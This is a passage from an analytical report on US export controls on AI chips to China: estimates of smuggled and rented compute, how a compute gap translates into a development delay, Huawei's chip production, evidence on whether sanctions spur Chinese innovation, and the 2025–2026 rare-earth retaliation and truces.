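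SemiAnalysis's figure is higher. In November 2026 Patel and colleagues reported that China had ended up with enough restricted Nvidia chips to need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, not counting chips such as the H800 that Nvidia designed to stay within the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, the total is one million.

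SemiAnalysis tracks AI chips from production to destination and consistently finds more chips leaving the factories than it can locate in data centres outside China. Nanos and colleagues support this with public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the mismatch arises because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's.

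This gap proves only that goods travel through other countries, which is often legal. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers that China can buy freely. The price is stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these shipments probably contained AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, because BIS's new policy covers only shipments sent directly from the United States.

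The trade figures account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would be 27,500 servers. If each had eight chips, a common design, they would hold 220,000 chips and need about a third of a gigawatt. The rest of the estimate covers earlier years and routes missing from these figures, including re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. The estimate relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check it.

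On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips there. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

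Huang's testimony largely settles whether smuggling happens, but not how much. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about legal or semi-legal access. In his opening statement, he cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

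### Turning a shortage into a delay

A shortage of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, can be expressed as a delay. Suppose the leading side's compute multiplies by g every year and the other side has 1/k as much. The other side is where the leader was T years ago, when the leader also had 1/k of what it has today. Over those T years the leader's compute grew by a factor of g multiplied by itself T times, so:

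gᵀ = k, and therefore T = ln k / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. According to Ansari, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, which makes g equal to 4. If k is 10, the delay is ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a wider range, with demand for AI compute doubling every 6 to 10 months. If it doubles every 10 months, g is about 2.3 and the same shortage causes a delay of about 2.8 years.

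| Leader's compute divided by the other side's (k) | Delay if compute grows 4-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 7 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 26 months | 43 months |

If compute grows 4-fold a year, each halving of the other side's compute adds six months of delay. Cutting it from a half of the leader's compute to a quarter adds six months, and adding another six would require cutting it to an eighth. If smuggling and rental double the other side's compute, they shorten the delay by six months, whether k was 20 or 4 to begin with.

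The delay stays constant only if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows 4-fold a year and the other side's only 3-fold, k rises from 7 to 9.3 after a year, and the delay lengthens from 17 months to 19. For a given k, faster growth shortens the delay in months, but the leader makes more progress in each month.

The formula assumes that all compute goes into training the next model. But a laboratory with fewer chips can put a larger share of them into one big training run, and may match a rival that has more chips but divides them among many projects. It then has less compute left to run its models, because every answer a model gives also takes compute.

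Even if China trained a model as good and as efficient as America's best, with a seventh of the chips it could serve only about a seventh as many requests at once, or run a seventh as many AI agents. Its companies would have to charge more, limit customers' use or offer weaker models. Its researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, which would slow development of the next model. If China wants to use AI throughout its economy or army, this limit may matter more than a few months' delay in training.

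### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, which would make k, the ratio between them, roughly 7. The delay would then be about 17 months at 4-fold annual growth. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad towards China's share would reduce k, because the estimate assigns them to the countries where they are installed.

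ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. That would be about 1.4 million of the 2.8 million, leaving about the same number from legal imports and domestic production. Epoch AI's figures imply 1.2 million from these last two sources at the end of 2025, so the three estimates are reasonably consistent. If Grunewald is right, smuggling and renting have nearly doubled China's compute and shortened its delay by almost six months.

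The gap in what the models can do looks smaller. In November 2026 a group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind America's, according to EconoTimes. The Rhodium study mentioned at the start, which rated the two sides' models as level, would make the gap smaller still. At 4-fold growth, the formula gives a lag of six to nine months when k is between 2 and 2.8, so Chinese models perform as if their developers had a third to a half of American compute, rather than a seventh.

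Concentrating compute on a few large training runs could explain some of this difference, and more efficient methods could explain some of the rest. Chinese developers can also learn from research published abroad. A chip shortage should have its greatest effect on how many people and companies can use the best models, which a comparison of those models doesn't measure.

### How much of the gap comes from the controls

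China would probably have less compute than the United States even without export controls. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by ABC News, and the agency expected another 75 per cent increase in 2026. Memory and chip packaging are scarce everywhere. Under free trade, Chinese companies would have had to outbid those companies for the same limited supply.

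The delay added by the controls depends on what k would have been without them. If k is 7 now and would have been 3, they have added ln(7/3) / ln 4 years, or about 7 months. If it would have been 2, they have added 11 months, and if 5, only 3 months. Nobody can observe what k would have been, so all three values are guesses, but they suggest that the controls have delayed China's compute growth by months rather than several years.

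The leaks are evidence that the controls restrict China, since Chinese companies would have little reason to buy from smugglers or rent servers in Malaysia if they could get enough good chips at home. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington began allowing those sales, which suggests that lifting a restriction doesn't automatically bring in many chips. The conditions and payment that Washington requires discourage buyers, and China's government may not want its companies to depend on Nvidia again.

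Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap the controls create will last. Their main precedent is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from American and European competitors. But textile machines improved more slowly than AI chips do, so a country that obtained one could use it for years. To keep up, China would need a steady supply of new chips or its own industry to make them.

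There is no sign that China has changed any AI or military policy in return for chips. Washington hasn't asked it to, and the licence conditions concern only the chips and their users. Beijing still condemned the November rule as "economic coercion". The H200 sales were meant to keep Chinese companies using American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that the sales help these companies train advanced models in the short term but don't appear to have altered China's push to build its own AI hardware and software.

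## Whether denial speeds up domestic substitutes

American controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, which is an opportunity for any Chinese supplier that can fill the gap. If the controls create a Chinese chip industry that would not otherwise exist, they could eventually end the dependence that makes them work. Judging this requires estimating how fast Chinese suppliers would have improved without the controls.

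### How denial helps and hinders local suppliers

A new chipmaker in an open market struggles because its first products are worse than the established ones, so few customers want them, and without customers it lacks the money and experience to improve. Denial raises the price of foreign chips, which customers may have to smuggle. It also gives local suppliers a guaranteed market and the government a security reason to subsidise them. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) describes how American controls, together with Beijing's subsidies, cheap energy and purchasing preferences, have created a captive market for Huawei.

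Subsidies without denial can fail even for simple products. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how China gave its producers more than $20 million to learn to make ballpoint pen tips. A state-owned steelmaker announced success two years later, but in 2023 China's imports of pen tips were still growing. Pen makers could still buy Swiss and Japanese tips, and did, whereas an embargo would have forced them to use Chinese ones.

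But denial can also deprive local suppliers of what they need. Chipmakers depend on foreign machines and on engineers who know how to run them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. So while the American ban on selling chips increases demand for Chinese chips, the ban on selling chipmaking machines restricts their supply.

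Some analysts who want to slow China down still oppose cutting off most sales. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) argues that every yuan an American firm earns in China is one that a Chinese firm doesn't earn. This argument is stronger for ordinary goods than for AI chips, because an Nvidia chip sold to a Chinese laboratory may take a sale from Huawei but also helps to train a Chinese model.

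### Huawei's losses and recovery

Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips. In 2018 Congress barred American government agencies from buying its equipment. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei to the Entity List, which meant exporters needed a licence to supply it with controlled goods. A year later BIS extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and in September 2020 TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

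Huawei's revenue fell 29 per cent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Part of the fall came from the loss of Honor, a cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold because it could no longer get enough parts. In 2023 Huawei returned to the high-end market with a phone whose processor SMIC had made in China. By 2024 its revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, and it has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

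The restrictions therefore delayed Huawei's growth by several years but didn't destroy the company. AI chips are harder to replace with domestic ones, because a phone needs only one main processor, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of much larger chips.

Huawei's early AI chips also relied on foreign parts, so part of its apparent success at replacing foreign technology was a failure to enforce the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that TSMC made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, despite the ban. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

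### Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's

The table gives estimates by Epoch AI for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total processing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best available process | 113 million | 224 million |

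Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide less than 4 per cent as much total processing power. In 8-bit operations, its best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The difference in practice is probably larger, because Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of its chips' capacity.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use a slower, more common type of memory. Another 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

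Processors may be less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. McGuire is more doubtful because the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C before it, which could mean SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume.

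Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, so it is unclear how many of SMIC's dies work, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. If defects are spread evenly, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. If D were 0.2 per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26 per cent of the larger dies and 45 per cent of the smaller ones would work. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to waste less silicon, even though this made the chip weaker.

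Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can supply. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. But leading Chinese laboratories still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips.

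Huawei has brought its next chip forward to early 2027, but the system built around it will link only 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. Experts quoted in SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, blame shortages of memory and production capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, and the gap between single chips to grow next year from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold.

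Chinese suppliers have gained far more in market share. They sold 41 per cent of the AI chips bought in China in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 per cent from a claimed 95 per cent before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. However, China can have less computing power than it would without the controls, even if its suppliers hold a larger share of the market.

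A rough calculation suggests that export controls leave China with less computing power this year than it would have under free trade, even if they brought its whole AI chip industry into existence. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. If China bought only 10 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output under free trade, it would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will produce. Other Chinese designers add little, since Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power that ChinaTalk counts. The balance could change later if China's industry keeps growing.

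### The 2007 rule and Chinese patents

The most detailed evidence that denial can cause innovation comes from an older and narrower American export control. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule on goods that could help China's armed forces. The rule required exporters to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put the goods to military use.

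The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 of them before it took effect. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products from the removed categories, from 2000 to 2013. They measured how much more the first group changed than the second. For example, if patents per firm rose from 10 to 18 in the first group and from 10 to 13 in the second, the estimated effect would be 5. Their main sample had 10,382 firms.

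The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Applications related to the restricted technologies rose by 65.1 per cent.

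Liu and colleagues also looked at 1,998 Chinese suppliers. Those that made the restricted products increased their related patent applications by 361 per cent, but from a very low base. The figures imply a rise from about 2 applications a year per 100 suppliers to about 9. The researchers identified these suppliers from 2014 tax records, so the sample may favour firms that did well after the rule.

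The results for the importing firms are more robust. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. The number of patents eventually granted also rose, which suggests that firms weren't just copying foreign inventions.

More patents didn't make the affected firms better off, at least by 2013. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. The study also can't show that China as a whole became more innovative. If the affected firms hired engineers away from other firms, their gains in patents would have come at those firms' expense. The title of a 2026 article about the research, Blanding and Wen's *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China’s Innovation Surge*, therefore overstates the evidence.

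The restricted products made up only about 6 per cent of China's imports from the United States. A firm that lost one input could still buy most of the equipment it needed to develop a replacement. Chinese chipmakers today have lost access to many of their most important tools as well.

### Studies that find less benefit

*The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) finds that American tariffs on Chinese exports discouraged Chinese innovation, while sanctions had no significant effect either way in the period it covers. This fits the idea that a guaranteed market matters for innovation, since tariffs take customers away from Chinese firms, whereas denial can bring them customers.

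Researchers in Xi'an studied nearly 1,000 Chinese high-tech companies from 2010 to 2020 and found that American sanctions increased their patent applications by 57.6 per cent. But according to South China Morning Post's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, they also found that innovation had become more expensive and less efficient. Han, Jiang and Mei similarly conclude that separating the two countries' technology produces more patents but not more profits. A firm that has to reinvent something it used to buy may file many patents and still be worse off.

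Controls can also hurt innovation in the country that imposes them. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that when Washington sanctioned Chinese firms, their American suppliers lost 2.93 per cent of their stock market value, while their Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 per cent. The American suppliers' innovation declined too. Nvidia is probably less exposed to this, because it can barely keep up with American demand and can find other buyers for most of what it doesn't sell to China.

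### Getting more from fewer chips

A target can also make up for missing chips by using the ones it has more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), so it needs much less computation than a model of the same size that uses them all. American researchers had done much of the early work on this approach, and DeepSeek published its own improvements, which American laboratories could then use.

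If the leader has seven times as much compute as the target and compute grows 4-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a delay of 17 months. If the target finds a way to do twice as much with each chip, the effective ratio falls to 3.5 and the delay to 11 months. Once the leader adopts the same method, the ratio returns to 7 and the delay to 17 months. A published improvement therefore helps the target catch up permanently only if the leader can't use it as well. Laboratories that keep their own methods secret can even gain from a rival's publications without helping the rival in return.

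However, the sender may care less about its lead than about whether the target can build a particular system, such as one that finds security flaws in critical software. If that takes 80,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will take 10,000 in three years. The sender will have better models by then, but chip controls will be much less able to keep the target from building the original system.

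Chip designers can also economise on scarce parts. A model first reads a user's request, which takes a lot of computation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends more on fast memory. Huawei makes a version of the Ascend 950 for each job, so it can save its scarce fast memory for the version that writes answers. Huawei also links more chips together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system against 72 in a comparable Nvidia system, though CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China's strong electricity supply makes this substitute more practical there than in many other countries.

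### Why Chinese open-weight models have spread

Chinese models are popular abroad mostly for commercial reasons. Bruegel describes DeepSeek's models as highly competitive on price and performance. Publishing a model also helps a developer that is short of chips reach users around the world, because other companies can run the model on their own hardware.

The developer gives up revenue in return, which may partly explain why Chinese AI firms earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic even though their models are heavily used. The chip controls may have made this trade more attractive, but they aren't needed to explain it. Meta published its Llama models despite having plenty of chips, and companies trying to catch up often give products away.

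Open-weight models may also help Huawei sell chips. Most AI developers have built on Nvidia's software, CUDA, which makes switching difficult. Because DeepSeek's models run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, developers can try Huawei's with less effort. But Huawei counts only 5,270 active developers a month, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and it has said that it can't yet meet demand within China, let alone abroad.

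### Separating the effect of the controls from China's own plans

China was trying to replace foreign technology long before the chip controls, including through its Made in China 2025 plan, which dates from 2015. Kennedy finds that the results vary widely by industry. China leads the world in electric vehicles, has made little headway in commercial aircraft, and has so far failed in advanced semiconductors. Electric vehicles show that Chinese industries can catch up without an embargo to push them.

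Chinese AI chips were improving too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 but only about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Some of that progress came before the 2022 controls, and the 910C used dies made by TSMC. The gap is now widening as Huawei turns to SMIC to make its dies, which suggests that losing foreign manufacturers has so far hurt Chinese chips more than a protected market has helped them.

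A better test would compare technologies that Beijing was equally eager to replace, some under American controls and others freely available. If Chinese versions of the restricted ones improved faster, the controls would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to measure cost, reliability and working output, since firms can patent things they never manage to produce.

Government support complicates any such comparison. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) find in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that Chinese firms under stricter sanctions received more state support. If Beijing gave that support because of the sanctions, any innovation it funded is partly an effect of the sanctions. But Washington may have sanctioned some of these firms because Beijing had already chosen them as national champions, in which case they might have received the support anyway.

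Few of Nvidia's H200s have reached mainland China since Washington began to allow their sale, partly because of the conditions on the sales and partly because Beijing pushes data centres to buy Chinese chips. This suggests that American rules aren't the only thing keeping Chinese customers with Huawei. McGuire thought in late 2025 that China was turning down weaker Nvidia chips to bargain for better ones. But if Beijing means to protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does, relaxing the controls won't take many customers from Huawei.

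## How targets retaliate and what that does to the sender

China needs years to replace foreign chips but can stop exporting minerals within days. The damage starts when foreign factories use up their stocks. In 2025 China used this tactic against the United States, which then dropped or suspended several of its own measures.

### Why the sender may give up first

In the inequality used earlier, a target concedes when q × s × C is greater than V + R. Retaliation can lower s, the chance that the sender sustains its sanctions. With C at 20, q at 0.9 and V + R at 14, an s of 0.8 was just enough to make the target concede. If the target can hurt the sender enough to reduce s to 0.5, the left side falls to 9 and the target resists. The sender would then have to raise C above 31, which might bring harsher retaliation.

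Once both sides are imposing costs, the outcome depends on how long each will bear them, and the side losing more each month can still outlast the other. Suppose the sender loses 5 a month and values winning at 30, while the target loses 6 a month and values winning at 60. The sender's losses exceed the value of winning after six months, but the target's do so only after ten.

China had the minerals needed for such a contest long before it had the laws. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, a paper for India's Takshashila Institution, argues that the United States could pressure China into accepting its demands as late as 2018. China's Export Control Law of 2020 then authorised retaliation against other countries' export controls. It also covered foreign products containing controlled Chinese components, much as American rules cover foreign chips made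 with American tools.

### From tariffs to magnets

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and related products. Three of the seven (samarium, dysprosium and terbium) go into the permanent magnets used in cars and industrial machinery, according to Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the controls. The licences applied to exports to every country, so European and Japanese manufacturers also had to wait for them.

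The United States and China raised tariffs on each other to well over 100 per cent, then agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut them for 90 days. The next day the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, China responded by stopping rare-earth exports entirely. Chinese customs data show, however, that magnet exports continued in May at about a quarter of their level a year earlier. The drop was still enough to disrupt production, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets.

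Washington looked for chokepoints of its own. It restricted chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military importance, and it suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two sides agreed that China would issue rare-earth licences, and that the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had blocked in April. According to CSIS, Washington also agreed, at least implicitly, not to add new export controls on China.

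### The affiliates rule and the November truce

That understanding lasted about three months. At the end of September, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a listed company could often buy controlled goods through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. The affiliates rule was meant to prevent this, but it also restricted a very large number of companies at once. BIS had added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the list from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024, and many of them had subsidiaries.

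China answered on 9 October with its broadest controls so far. It added five more rare earths, along with production equipment and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond powder. The controls also covered foreign-made goods that contained more than a set share of Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology, so a magnet maker in Germany could have needed Beijing's permission to sell to a customer in Texas. President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

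Trump and President Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Trump lowered tariffs, while China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy American soybeans again and pause its rare-earth controls, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). From 10 November the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October measures for the same period.

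China kept the April licences, however. Asiatopro cites the Japanese trade organisation JETRO, which judged from companies' enquiries that the April measures had affected business the most. So Beijing got the affiliates rule suspended in return for giving up controls it had announced a month earlier.

### What happened when the truce ran out

The affiliates rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but after trade talks in September, the two governments extended the truce by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule until 10 January 2027, and China extended its own suspension to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

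A week later Washington announced the rule on remote access to AI chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as quoted in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But on 19 November Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen, their third of the year. They left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

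On 24 November China went further and extended its separate suspension of the 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese government institute who calls the extension a sign of goodwill. Beijing does not appear to have announced any countermeasure to the remote-access rule by early December.

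| Measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths, equipment and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for the US military | December 2024 | In force |
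| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US remote-access rule | November 2026 | In force |

China had reacted more sharply in August, when American agencies restricted Chinese goods including cotton, drones and robots. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, penalised several American organisations and opened an investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The commerce ministry described these measures as restrained.

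Beijing may have responded more mildly in November to protect the truce before the next Trump–Xi meeting, expected in December, or to save its strongest threat for the January deadline. It may also mind the remote-access rule less than its statements suggest. The rule hurts Chinese laboratories that rent Nvidia chips abroad, but it gives them another reason to buy from Huawei, which Beijing wants them to do.

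### Why Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 and H200

The reversals on Nvidia's chips could have been concessions to Chinese retaliation, favours to an influential company, or changes of mind about what serves American interests. There is evidence for all three explanations, but the evidence differs between the two chips.

Retaliation is a strong explanation for Washington's reversal on the H20 chip. CSIS lists the chip among Washington's concessions in June 2025 in exchange for rare-earth licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July that the sales were part of the magnet deal. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had denied in June that the United States was trading chips for rare earths, but by July he too called the H20 a bargaining chip. These later statements aren't conclusive, because officials have some reason to present a reversal as a clever trade. But the timing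 fits, since Washington blocked the chip in April and agreed to release it once factories were short of magnets.

Nvidia also had a lot to gain from resuming sales, having written off about $4.5 billion because of the H20 restrictions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump days before the company announced in July that H20 sales would resume, and again in December 2025, less than a week before Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. These meetings show that Nvidia had access to the president, but not that it changed his mind.

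Huang and some of Trump's advisers believed that selling Nvidia's chips to China would also benefit the United States, because Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology and Huawei would earn less. Lutnick made this argument for the H20 too, noting that Nvidia had several better chips it wasn't selling to China. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of Nvidia's lobbying from officials' own convictions, since Nvidia may have succeeded by persuading them that its interests were also the country's.

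The evidence that retaliation led the United States to allow sales of the H200 is much weaker. China had already suspended its October controls when Trump approved the sales, and he asked for a share of the proceeds rather than anything from Beijing. Chinese companies then bought few of the chips, partly because their government discouraged them. Beijing would probably have been keener on the H200 if it had used its rare-earth leverage to obtain it. Trump may still have hoped the sales would help preserve the truce.

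The remote-access rule is a rough test of these explanations. China still had a strong hold on rare earths in November 2026, yet Washington tightened its controls, so fear of retaliation can't have been decisive then. The rule also came out days after Huang resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and before Nvidia reinstated him, which fits the view that he had been holding such rules back. But the rule was so detailed that officials must have started work on it well before he resigned, and the scandal itself made chip sales to China harder to defend.

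CSIS is more concerned with how the reversals look to others. Washington had told its allies that the chip controls were essential to national security, then used them in a trade deal. An allied government that restricts its own exporters at Washington's request now has to consider that Washington may drop the policy and leave that government to face Chinese retaliation alone.

### The limit on emergency tariffs

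The United States lost one way to escalate on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president couldn't impose broad tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), as CSIS's *The Limits of Coercion* notes. Trump had used this 1977 law to raise tariffs on China within days, simply by declaring an emergency.

Other laws still allow tariffs, but with more conditions. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the government must first investigate another country's trade practices. Section 122 is quicker, but it caps tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. A threat to add 100 per cent within three weeks, like the one Trump made in October 2025, would now be much less believable. The tariffs he lowered in the Busan deal were also imposed under IEEPA, so the ruling removed part of what Washington could offer.

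The ruling didn't affect export controls, which BIS bases mainly on a 2018 law, or the president's power to freeze assets and block transactions. It therefore makes chips and software more important in any future contest with China. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, quoted by Ganglani, thinks both sides have already moved from tariffs to export controls. If chip controls are its main remaining bargaining tool, a government that wants them to delay China's AI will come under pressure to trade them away.

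### What allies and companies pay

A target can also hurt the sender indirectly, by cutting off supplies to a third country. In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan during a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. Over the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and rare-earth shipments by 78 per cent, according to CSIS. Japan processes many of these materials for American carmakers, chipmakers and weapons manufacturers, so a long shortage there would also hurt the United States.

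China's pressure on Japan seems to have failed politically. Takaichi's party won a large parliamentary majority soon afterwards, on a platform of self-sufficiency and stronger defence. CSIS treats the result as a backlash against China. Voters had other reasons to support her, but the restrictions clearly didn't turn them against her.

Companies are easier to pressure than states because they can't retaliate. China's competition regulator can review a merger between two foreign companies if both do some business in China, and can delay its decision indefinitely. In 2018 the American chip designer Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP after eight other regulators had approved it but China's hadn't, and paid NXP $2 billion in compensation. In 2025 the same regulator approved a merger between Synopsys and Ansys, two American software firms, only after Washington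 eased its controls on chip-design software.

Nvidia faces a case of this kind. In 2020 China's regulator let it buy the networking company Mellanox on condition that it keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later made that impossible. In December 2024, a week after Washington tightened those controls, the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the condition. The penalty could reach a tenth of its annual sales. Kumar believes Beijing is leaving the case open as a bargaining chip.

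A government's measures also hurt its own companies. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days for an American export licence, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays. The remote-access rule has also hurt businesses in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators who had signed up Chinese customers now want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and that lenders have paused financing for such projects.

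### Stockpiles and new suppliers

A sender can prepare for retaliation by holding stocks and finding other suppliers. As a rough guide, the damage from losing an input is

monthly loss × (months needed to replace the supply − months of stock)

A factory with two months' stock of magnets would lose $220 million if its supply were cut off, assuming it needs 24 months to find and test a new source and loses $10 million for each month without magnets. With a year's stock, it would lose $120 million. If it also halved the time needed to replace the supply, it would lose nothing.

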